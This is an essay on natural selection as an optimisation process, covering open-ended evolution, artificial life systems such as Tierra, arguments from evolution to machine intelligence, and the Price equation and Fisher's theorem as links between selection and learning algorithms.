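# Evolution as an optimisation process, and whether self-replication and open-ended evolution can be achieved artificially

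## What natural selection does, and what the argument claims

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin set it out at length in *On the Origin of Species* a year later. Natural selection explains, without a designer, why organisms suit their surroundings so well, such as why wolves run fast or why eyes focus. Over some four billion years, it has produced microbes, forests and human brains.

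Many people have drawn lessons for engineering from that record. They reason that if such a simple rule led to minds, people should be able to build minds too, and perhaps also machines that copy themselves and artificial worlds that produce new creatures indefinitely. Others think the record supports much less. Much of the disagreement is about what the rule includes and leaves out.

### The conditions

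The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. First, individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Second, individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more. The population evolves while all three principles hold. Biologists define fitness as the expected number of offspring that an individual or type leaves in a given environment.

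Lewontin noted that the list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through genes or culture. It also doesn't require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals don't have to be alive either. Lewontin cites experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chain molecule that can carry genetic information, in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme makes mistakes, and some of the faulty copies multiply faster. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary RNA every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. The definition of fitness has to mention the environment because the same mutation was a large advantage with the chemical present and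 no advantage without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry collects cases philosophers have found that the three principles handle badly. Two types can leave the same average number of offspring, yet one takes over because it breeds twice as fast. A population can also satisfy the principles and still settle into a stable mixture of types. These cases are problems for the exact wording of a definition, but they don't affect Darwin's own sort of example, in which wolves with longer legs catch more prey, raise more pups and pass on the trait.

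Evolution does not plan ahead. Copying errors happen whether or not they would help, and selection spreads a variant only because of its effect on reproduction at the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of feathers, which, according to a leading theory, first helped dinosaurs regulate their temperature and only later served for flight.

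The essayist Andy Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, calls natural selection an "almost tautological observation that better replicators end up more common". That is a fair description, but it implies only that better replicators spread where they exist. Whether they exist, and whether they are more complicated than the ones they replace, depends on other factors.

### From a small advantage to a complex design

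Take a type with relative fitness 1.1, meaning that it leaves 1.1 offspring for every one that its rivals leave, and let it start at 1% of a large population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives the standard formula for the change in its share $p$ over one generation:

$$\Delta p = \frac{s\,p(1-p)}{1+s\,p}$$

Here $s$ is the advantage, 0.1. The formula is easier to follow in odds, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ of the type to its rivals, because the odds multiply by $1+s$ each generation. They start at 1 to 99, so they must grow by a factor of 99 to become even. Since $1.1^{48}$ is about 97 and $1.1^{49}$ is about 107, the type passes 50% in the forty-ninth generation. Its share grows slowly at first, reaching 2.6% after ten generations and 9.9% after twenty-five. Growth slows again near the top, and the type takes 97 generations to reach 99%. Nobody has to compare the two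 types or know which one is ahead. In a small population, luck also matters, and a better type can die out before it becomes common.

Selection can spread a trait that already exists, but making an eye requires many small improvements to accumulate. Arthur calculates how much difference accumulation makes, using a toy model from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each showing a letter, and opens on METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter needs about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right one after another. Adding searchers helps far less than keeping partial successes. A billion people making a billion random guesses each could expect to hit a phrase of only about 12 letters.

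Arthur points out that the lock has a target phrase, which natural selection does not. The model also assumes that every correct letter helps. Biologists discuss that assumption using a fitness landscape, a picture of all possible designs in which height stands for fitness and neighbours differ by one mutation. The lock's landscape is a single smooth hill. Arthur's other example has a rougher landscape. The task is to change HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, and every string on the way must be an English word. One route is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. A string that is not a word stands for an offspring that dies.

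This route to TAIL goes through TELL, even though TELL matches TAIL in no more places than TEAL did. Researchers call such a design a stepping stone, meaning an intermediate from which a later design can be reached, though the two may not resemble each other. In Arthur's model, if at least one viable route exists, the waiting time grows in proportion to the length of the word, whereas with random guessing it grows exponentially. If no viable route exists, selection will not bring a population to the designs on the other side of the gap, however good they are.

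### Fitness, scores and losses

Computer scientists have copied natural selection since the early days of computing. Eiben and Smith explain in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that a programmer builds an evolutionary algorithm by choosing a data structure to represent candidate solutions, a way to measure their quality, and procedures for selecting parents and for mutating or recombining them. The quality measure, called the fitness function, is an explicit rule written by a designer.

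In nature, Eiben and Smith note, an observer works out fitness afterwards, from which organisms survived and reproduced. An evolutionary algorithm reverses this order, calculating fitness first and using it to determine which candidates reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, and their collection of anecdotes shows how a score can fail to capture what the breeder wants. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like wriggling, but the winners were tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over.

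Lehman and colleagues also describe digital worlds with no score, where programs compete for memory or processor time and those that manage to copy themselves remain. Nobody specifies a result in these worlds, so a mistake like Sims's has no counterpart there. The same is true of animals. As Toffoli observed in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* (2000), a cheetah needed only some advantage over its rivals, which stealth or a different metabolism might have supplied. People describe its evolution as a search for speed because they already know that speed was the result.

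Most modern AI systems come from a different procedure, called gradient descent. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. During training, a loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

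| | Natural selection | Evolutionary algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Heritable traits, through copying errors and recombination | Data structures, through random changes and recombination | The parameters of one network, through calculated changes |
| What scores the variants | No advance score; some leave more offspring | A fitness function | A loss |
| What stays | The lineages that reproduce | The candidates that the algorithm selects | The latest parameter values |

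The writer Robert Wright told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that training a language model is basically trial and error, which strengthens the connections that improve performance. He grants that, unlike in natural selection, the changes are better than random, because backpropagation calculates how each connection contributed to an error. This is a little like how the naturalist Lamarck thought evolution worked.

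Gradient descent resembles natural selection, but less closely than "trial and error" suggests. In its plain form, it calculates one change at a time and makes it, rather than trying several variants and discarding the bad ones. It has no population and no reproduction. Arthur still counts it as a kind of selection, with fitness equal to minus the loss, and compares its directed changes to selective breeding. Breeding is also the better comparison because an engineer chooses the loss before training begins. Some theorists go further and treat selection and learning as mathematically the same process.

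### Why copying is not enough

A system replicates itself when its own operation produces the copy, rather than something outside it. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that Spiegelman's RNA does not meet this standard, because an enzyme copies it. A computer program that writes its own instructions into unused memory does, although it needs a processor to run on, much as a bacterium needs food. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s.

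Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new or more complex forms with no apparent limit. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes by building them, have not agreed on a more precise definition or on how to measure it. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several rival definitions. One requires only that a system keep evolving new forms without settling at an optimum, while another requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely.

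*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) sorts open-ended evolution into four kinds. They are the ongoing appearance of interesting new entities and interactions, changes in how well a lineage can evolve, major transitions in which separate individuals merge into a larger one, and shifts of meaning within a system, such as the changing use of tags on a website. The paper concedes that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but the word is hard to drop because a system can

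produce new entities indefinitely that are all statistically much alike, as a model by Hintze discussed in the paper does.

Spiegelman's group showed that copying and selection can meet Lewontin's principles for a long time and still produce a simpler molecule. They moved samples of RNA from one tube to the next for 74 rounds. *Viruses and Evolution* gives the length of the original molecule, which came from a virus that infects bacteria, as 4,217 units and that of the final one as 218. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had lost all three of its genes and kept the stretch that the copying enzyme recognises. Shorter chains copy faster, and the genes were of no use in a tube that supplied everything the RNA needed.

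Evolution can go further in a richer setting, but it can still stall. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes *Tierra*, a system Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Ray placed one self-copying program in a block of computer memory. Copying errors produced variants, and the system removed older programs when the memory filled up. Faster copiers evolved, then parasites that used the copying code of longer programs, then hosts that resisted the parasites. But in each run, new variants eventually stopped making any difference to reproduction.

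Taylor allows that bigger populations and longer runs might change this, but puts more of the blame on design, because the programmer had fixed in advance what an organism consists of and how organisms can interact. Taylor takes such systems to show that self-reproduction with heritable mutation and selection is not enough by itself to explain open-ended evolution. Packard and colleagues answer "not necessarily" to the question of whether innovation is open-ended.

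### Three conclusions and four disputes

People who argue from evolution to machines tend to conflate three conclusions that need separate arguments: that self-replication, open-ended evolution and minds can each be achieved artificially. Life on Earth is relevant to all three, since unguided processes produced cells that copy themselves, a biosphere that has kept changing, and brains.

Self-replication is easy in software, as *Tierra* shows, and much harder for a machine that must gather materials and assemble its own copy. *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* treats some kind of evolution as a necessary consequence of error-prone replication, but open-endedness does not follow in the same way. Minds might require neither self-replication nor open-endedness. A language model does not reproduce during training, and if systems of that type can have minds, then artificial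 minds are achievable even if every artificial ecosystem eventually stops producing anything new. Soros and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 claim that open-endedness is essential for any artificial superhuman intelligence. If so, the most ambitious version of machine intelligence would depend on achieving the open-endedness that *Tierra* did not.

Four questions determine how far the history of life supports any of this. The first, on which people disagree, is whether natural selection has an objective, which is a quantity that a search process is meant to raise or lower, such as a score or a loss. If reproductive success counts as an objective, evolution and neural network training are both optimisation, and success in one is evidence about the other. That inference is weaker if fitness is only a summary of which organisms happened to survive.

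A separate worry is that the simple rule of natural selection may have needed a series of rare accidents to produce observers on Earth. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced them, so the fact that it did so here may be weak evidence of how often it does.

Even a process that was bound to succeed could be useless as a recipe if it takes a whole planet and billions of years. Eiben and Smith write that "Evolution is a slow learner", though they add that computing power keeps growing and that evolutionary algorithms are easy to run in parallel. The combination lock example shows that cumulative search can take far fewer attempts than guessing, but it doesn't show how much computation it would take to evolve a brain.

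The last dispute is over whether a fixed goal helps or hinders. Gradient descent needs a loss, and a breeder needs a target. Ray, quoted by Taylor, held that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms under it are not free to invent their own fitness functions. If Ray is right, the fixed score that makes a search manageable also keeps it from finding much of what evolution produced.

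## The case that a blind process producing minds shows machines can have them

Computers of the 1970s could play chess at a good amateur level, but they could barely recognise speech or interpret camera images. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI researchers should still expect to succeed, because evolution had already produced intelligence.

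### Birds and aeroplanes

Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly, and intelligent animals similarly show that thinking is possible. He argued that flight is very hard without a good ratio of power to weight, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly, so builders should get a clumsy machine into the air first and refine it later. He estimated that computers were between 100,000 and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing, and that the industry could close the gap in ten years.

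Moravec thought that technology and evolution work in essentially the same way, by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining successes. In both, the number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts, so it helps to build small units and join them into larger ones, as evolution did with cells, organs and animals. Moravec concluded that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". Octopuses and birds gave his argument extra support, since their intelligence depends on brain structures that evolved separately from the human ones.

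The AI pioneer John McCarthy's computer files include *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which objects to an earlier paper with much of the same content. The commenter doubted that the AI ideas of the time would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and suspected that good enough programs could reach it on existing machines. The commenter also remarked that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". That is true, but it does not undermine Moravec's main inference, which is from what evolved to what people can design. The remark is a better objection to favouring neural networks just because animals have them.

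An example like the bird is called an existence proof because one actual case shows that a thing is possible. It doesn't show how to produce another case, what resources that would take or when it will happen. According to Ornithopter Zone's *Manned Ornithopters*, birds inspired the unmanned flapping machines that inventors flew in France in the 1870s, but the aeroplanes that later carried people had fixed wings. The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity describes learning to fly as gradually shedding our knowledge of birds.

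It is harder to judge from evolution's example how much work building a mind would take. An imaginary objector in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* points out that evolution needed billions of generations to make birds, and suggests that engineers might have to crash and breed large populations of flying machines. The essay's historical data support the opposing prediction that flight would arrive once engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Moravec's similar forecast for minds, which put human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", was much less accurate, and the examples of birds and octopuses could not have corrected it.

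### From evolution to a mechanical mind

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the argument in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He measures intelligence by behaviour, so the conclusion does not imply that such a system would be conscious. The argument for the second premise is that people have foresight and evolution did not, so people should be able to produce that level of intelligence much faster.

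Chalmers considers the objections that evolution might have had supernatural help, followed a history too complex to duplicate, or needed enormous luck. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which excludes extraordinary luck as well as divine intervention. This makes the second premise easier to accept but the first harder. Biology supports the claim that human intelligence evolved, but the amended first premise also requires that it evolved without extraordinary luck, and the existence of people doesn't show that by itself.

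Masley argues that human thinking arose mechanically. If evolution was unguided, then nothing outside the process added information, and every part of human thinking came from physical parts, one small step at a time. Masley is responding to people who accept this about the body but still say that "real" understanding or creativity must be something more. Masley also draws on an argument from physics, which holds that only physical things affect the physical world. If evolution had used a non-physical ingredient, that ingredient would need to affect organisms enough to change how well they reproduce, yet too little for any physics experiment to have detected it, a combination Masley finds bizarre.

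This is a good argument against a non-physical ingredient that does something useful. It has less force against the view that consciousness is non-physical and has no effects, because selection could not have acted on it. But the argument for machine intelligence doesn't depend on the answer to that question. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness and still thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain. Similarly, Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, claims that current models think and understand without claiming that they have experiences.

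Even if minds are physical, an ordinary computer might not be able to have one. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain is a mechanical system but relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could build artificial systems that use those processes too. Artificial minds would then still be possible, but we could no longer claim that a faster computer would be enough. Penrose's objection looks weaker now that ordinary digital computers can do so much of what people once thought required a mind.

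### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers's second premise leaves open whether people would design AI by any method that works or run evolution again on computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, treat the arguments for these two routes separately.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same |
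| Premise 2 | If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | The same |
| Premise 3 | If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the optimisation that natural selection carried out. |
| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | None |
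| Conclusion | Engineers will before long produce human-level machine intelligence. | Evolutionary algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence. |

"Non-hard" roughly means that small improvements lead from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, so that such brains would evolve on most planets with life. Both versions need this premise, but neither can simply assume it, since every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

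The rest of the argument from problem difficulty depends mostly on premise 3, the claim that if evolution found an algorithm for intelligence without unusual luck, such algorithms can't be very rare, and people should be able to find one too. But the problems that are difficult for human designers may differ from those that are difficult for blind search. Evolution can keep a brain that works without anyone understanding it, while an engineer who insists on understanding each part could be stuck for centuries.

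Shulman and Bostrom say that any optimism about engineers' abilities has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that too much of it makes the evolutionary premise "otiose", or unnecessary. If engineers are clever enough to solve even the problems that evolution cannot, we should expect them to build a mind whether or not evolution ever did.

As a toy example, suppose that building a mind initially seems equally likely to be easy, hard or extremely hard, and that evolution's success rules out "extremely hard". Someone who thinks engineers can solve only easy problems should then raise their estimate of the chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2, and someone who thinks engineers can also solve hard ones should raise it from 2/3 to 1. The estimate stays at 1 for someone who already thought engineers could solve all three kinds, and at 0 for someone who thinks they can solve none.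 So the evolutionary premise matters most to people with moderate confidence in engineers.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less confidence in human insight, because the search would find most of the design. It depends instead on computing power. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that simply repeating evolution on computers would remain out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing speed, unless better search methods reduced the computation needed by an enormous and unknown amount. They therefore turned to the argument from problem difficulty, which they considered more promising.

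Some researchers still want to follow evolution's route. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that a process that minimised no loss function produced the human brain, with its roughly 86 billion neurons, and proposes running such a process directly in computers. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) describes language models as fundamentally constrained by their training data and explores how to replicate the way nature generated intelligence. These are reasons to want artificial evolution, but whether anyone has the computing power to run enough of it is a separate question.

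### Does the success of trained AI confirm the argument?

By late 2026, engineers had built very capable AI systems, mainly by gradient descent on human-made data. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) reports an example from *The Emergent Mind*, a book by Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland. A model trained only to predict the next word can also do arithmetic, translate and reason, although it learns from about 100,000 times more text than a person reads in a lifetime.

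The evolutionary argument has done well as a forecast. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed, and listed machine learning as one of the routes that might. If anything, he was too cautious about timing, since he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. But a true conclusion doesn't make every argument for it sound. The success of trained systems most directly supports premise 3 of the problem-difficulty version, because engineers did find a workable method. They didn't find it by repeating evolution, so their success gives little support to the version about evolutionary algorithms.

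The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy stresses this last point. In an October 2025 interview, excerpted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy says that AI companies are not building animals, because "we're not doing training by evolution". They train their systems to imitate people and the data people have put on the internet, and Karpathy calls the results "ghosts". His essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, quoted in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. This fits Moravec's comparison rather well, because engineers achieved, or came close to achieving, what the existence proof showed was possible, using a method it did not specify.

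Yet in the same essay, as reproduced by MarketNews, Karpathy also calls pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "our crappy evolution". He reasons that animals are born with brains that evolution has already shaped, and that a neural network with billions of parameters also needs some way to avoid starting from scratch, which pretraining on internet documents provides. So even someone who rejects evolution as a recipe can see pretraining as a substitute for it.

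Others see training as a second case of the same phenomenon, in which a simple criterion yields complex abilities that nobody specified. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* opposes the analogy but states the parallel clearly. In both cases an outer algorithm repeatedly edits an inner one, as natural selection does with a brain and a learning procedure such as gradient descent does with a trained model. Robert Wright told Mounk that the organisers of the 1956 conference that gave AI its name expected to describe features of human thought precisely enough to put them in a machine. Engineers instead got capable machines without understanding how the brain works, which makes it easier to believe that a process with no understanding could have produced brains.

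If training is a second case, designs for intelligence are probably not so rare that evolution needed extraordinary luck to find one, since researchers found a workable design about seventy years after that conference. This would support premise 2, at least for the development of brains. It would not show that the origin of life or of complex cells was easy.

### What human data already contains

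The problem with this inference is that engineers used training data from people, whose brains evolution had already produced. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that a powerful enough learner exposed to language picks up a compressed model of the world and recovers many of the conceptual and causal structures behind human thought. Wright similarly told Mounk that training reverse-engineers some of the brain's hardwired features from human language and other human data.

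On this view, the engineers are like someone who opens the combination lock from the previous section by copying most of the letters from a person who has already opened it. The time this takes is a poor guide to how long the search would take without help.

The text also contains much that genes never did. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how each generation passes on part of what it learned during its lifetime, which gives the next generation better "training data" much faster than genetic change could. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, reports the host's point that evolution had to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it found something closer to an algorithm for learning than to a store of knowledge. Pretraining, by contrast, also gives a model a large store of knowledge.

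However, people also depend on inherited culture. Moravec suggested that modern humans may not be the most intelligent animals individually and attributed their power to culture, though the commenter in McCarthy's files disagreed. If an adult's abilities come partly from other people's discoveries, then "evolution produced human intelligence" leaves out culture's contribution, and learning from others can't be enough to disqualify a machine.

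The training data alone don't explain a model's abilities. A library holds the same sentences but can't add two numbers, so the learning procedure must contribute something. Companies also train models further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score on a task. That score can reward solutions that appear in no human text, so the training data need not limit what a model can do. However, this later training usually starts from a model that has already learned a great deal of human knowledge in pretraining.

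The reply that AI systems learn from human data does little to weaken the claim that machines can have the abilities we associate with minds, since a machine that learned its abilities from people still has them. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that intelligence is easy to find from scratch, which would be better tested by a system that reached comparable abilities without any human-made data.

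## The case that natural selection is a learning algorithm with an objective

Evolution's record is better evidence about machine learning if the two processes work in the same way. The equations for how a population evolves overlap a great deal with those for how a neural network's parameters change during training. Some researchers conclude from this that natural selection is a learning algorithm with fitness as its objective. The mathematics supports calling selection a learning algorithm better than it supports calling fitness its objective, because in many populations selection does not steadily increase any one quantity.

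### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published a general equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the simplest case, offspring are exact copies of their parents. Suppose type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, has trait value $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ offspring per individual. The mean trait value is $\bar z=\sum q_i z_i$ and the mean fitness is $\bar w=\sum q_i w_i$. After reproduction, type $i$ has a share of $q_i w_i/\bar w$, so the new mean trait value is $\sum q_i w_i z_i/\bar w$. Subtracting the old mean gives:

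$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\sum_i q_i w_i z_i-\bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

An insect that reproduces by cloning might have three types, making up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, with legs 10, 12 and 11 mm long and 1, 2 and 3 offspring each, respectively. The mean leg length is 10.8 mm, the mean fitness is 1.7 and the covariance between leg length and fitness is 0.44, so the mean leg length should increase by 0.44/1.7, or about 0.26 mm. Counting the offspring directly gives the same new mean, 11.06 mm. The type with the most offspring does not have the longest legs, and long legs may not even be useful. The mean increases as long as leg length covaries positively with the number of offspring.

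When offspring differ from their parents, the equation has a second term for the average difference. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, calls the first the selection term and the second the mutation term.

Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, notes that the Price equation is an identity, so it holds without any assumptions about why some types leave more offspring. If lightning happened to kill most of the short-legged insects one year, the covariance between leg length and number of offspring would be positive, just as it would be if long legs helped insects escape from birds. The equation is therefore good for bookkeeping, but obeying it is no evidence that a process is learning.

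### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so:

$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

The insects' fitness has a variance of 0.61, and its mean rises from 1.7 to 2.06. Since a variance can't be negative, mean fitness can't fall, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher announced a similar result, the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", according to which fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that Fisher thought of fitness as a continuous growth rate, so he didn't need to divide by the mean.

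If this were true of every population, selection would have a clear objective. But it requires offspring to be exact copies and each type to have a constant fitness. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, analyses populations in which a type's fitness $f_i$ depends on how common the various types are. With $p_i$ for the share of type $i$ and a dot for a rate of change, mean fitness changes at this rate:

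$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i \dot p_i f_i+\sum_i p_i \dot f_i$$

The first sum comes from fitter types becoming more common, and it always equals the variance in fitness. The second comes from changes in the fitnesses themselves, and it can be negative and as large in magnitude as the first.

Price and some later writers argued that Fisher meant only the first sum. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes Fisher's protest that he had "never, indeed, written about" mean fitness, though it also quotes remarks of his that seem to be about it. According to *The purpose of adaptation*, Fisher grouped all the other changes under "deterioration of the environment". Read this way, the theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that populations become fitter. Baez offers a replacement that holds more generally, in which the variance in fitness equals the square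 of the speed at which the population's composition changes, so variation in fitness always produces change but not necessarily improvement.

### The same calculation in three fields

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Iacovacci credits Harper and Shalizi with independently recognising in 2009 that selection among types follows the same formula.

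Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has one of three diseases, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A test then gives a result that occurs in 10% of patients with the first disease, 20% with the second and 30% with the third. The doctor's new probabilities equal the insects' new shares.

Computer scientists use the same calculation in the multiplicative-weights rule for deciding how far to trust several advisers. *Making the most of potential* gives a version that multiplies each adviser's weight by $1+\eta\ell$ and then rescales the weights. Here $\ell$ is the adviser's latest gain and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights change. With $\eta=1$ and gains of 0, 1 and 2, the multipliers are 1, 2 and 3.

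| | Before | Insects: offspring | Diseases: chance of the test result | Advisers: 1 + gain | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 29.4% |
| Second | 30% | 2 | 20% | 2 | 35.3% |
| Third | 20% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 35.3% |

Some training by reward also works this way. A program that chooses among a fixed set of options often turns a score for each option into a probability with the softmax formula. Engineers can train it by natural gradient, a version of gradient ascent that measures step size by how much the probabilities change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that each option's probability then grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. This is the replicator equation, the standard description of selection in continuous time. Ordinary gradient ascent gives a distorted version.

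Sex complicates the comparison because it breaks up combinations of genes that cloning would copy whole. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, build on a 2014 proof by Chastain and colleagues that sexual populations behave as if each gene were following the multiplicative-weights rule in a game with shared payoffs. The original proof required weak selection and an assumption about how gene versions combine, and Meir and Parkes remove both requirements. However, *Game changing mutation* points out that Chastain and colleagues did not show that the process converges or that it constantly raises fitness.

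Iacovacci raises two objections to calling selection Bayesian learning. The first is that the two match only when there is no mutation. Bayes' theorem changes the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses, whereas mutation turns some members of one type into another. A type that makes up none of the population also stays at zero however many times the calculation is repeated, so the part of evolution that resembles Bayesian updating can't produce a new design.

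The second objection, which Shalizi also made, is that Bayesian updating is only one of many examples of proportional growth with rescaling, so a process can follow the same formula without learning. Money in three savings accounts with different interest rates follows it, but nobody would say that the savings are learning which bank pays best.

Evolution has a better claim to be learning than the savings accounts do, because genes that worked in past environments become the starting point for later designs and so affect what can evolve next. Iacovacci prefers to describe evolution as causal inference, in which each mutation is a natural experiment with the parent as the control, and selection keeps the mutations that do no harm. Iacovacci develops this account only for asexual populations in unchanging environments.

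### Climbing a gradient

Many traits vary continuously, so biologists often follow their averages rather than the shares of separate types. Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s gives the change in those averages:

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}=\mathbf G\,\nabla\ln\bar W$$

The gradient $\nabla\ln\bar W$ lists how much the logarithm of mean fitness would rise if each trait's average increased slightly. The covariance matrix $\mathbf G$ records how much heritable variation each trait has and how far traits vary together. A trait with no heritable variation does not respond to selection on it, however useful a change would be.

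Suppose each extra centimetre of leg length raises a wolf's log fitness by 0.02 and each extra kilogram of weight lowers it by 0.01. Leg length and weight each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3 because long-legged wolves tend to be heavy. In one generation, average leg length increases by $4\times0.02-3\times0.01=0.05$ cm. Average weight also increases, by $3\times0.02-4\times0.01=0.02$ kg, even though selection favours lighter wolves and plain gradient ascent would have reduced weight. The population still moves toward higher fitness, but in a direction that depends on which variants it contains.

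Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this to a formula that covers most learning algorithms:

$$\Delta\theta=\mathbf M\mathbf f+\mathbf b+\boldsymbol\xi$$

$\theta$ stands for traits or parameters. The force $\mathbf f$ is usually the slope of performance, and the metric $\mathbf M$ rescales the step in each direction. The bias $\mathbf b$ covers changes from other sources, and $\boldsymbol\xi$ is random noise.

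Frank derives the first part from the Price equation. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits fitness against the trait. As the variation in the population shrinks, the slope approaches an ordinary gradient. The table applies the scheme to selection and three optimisers.

| | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
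| Natural selection | Covariance of traits | Slope of fitness | Differences between parents and offspring | Luck in survival and reproduction |
| Stochastic gradient descent | One fixed scale | Slope of performance | None | Random choice of training examples |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Slope of performance | None | None |
| Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks | A scale for each parameter, based on past gradients | Slope of performance | Momentum from earlier steps | Random choice of training examples |

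Frank says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. He also distinguishes a type's actual relative growth from its score on a performance function, since the two match only if the function includes every force that affects the types' shares. The formula does not include a performance function, so anyone who claims that evolution maximises performance has to provide one.

Two 2026 papers extend the analogy. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) uses the covariance matrix to define distances between possible organisms, so that distances are shorter in directions with more variation. With these distances, Lande's equation is gradient ascent on fitness, and the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness. Which learning algorithm evolution resembles depends on how the metric is related to the covariance of random fluctuations in selection, or noise covariance. If the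 metric is the noise covariance raised to the power $a$, then $a=0$ corresponds to stochastic gradient descent, $a=1$ to natural gradient and $a=1/2$ to something like Adam. Vanchurin conjectures that $a=1/2$ underlies biological complexity. Biologists have measured trait covariances extensively but have never measured the noise covariance, so there is no direct evidence for that value.

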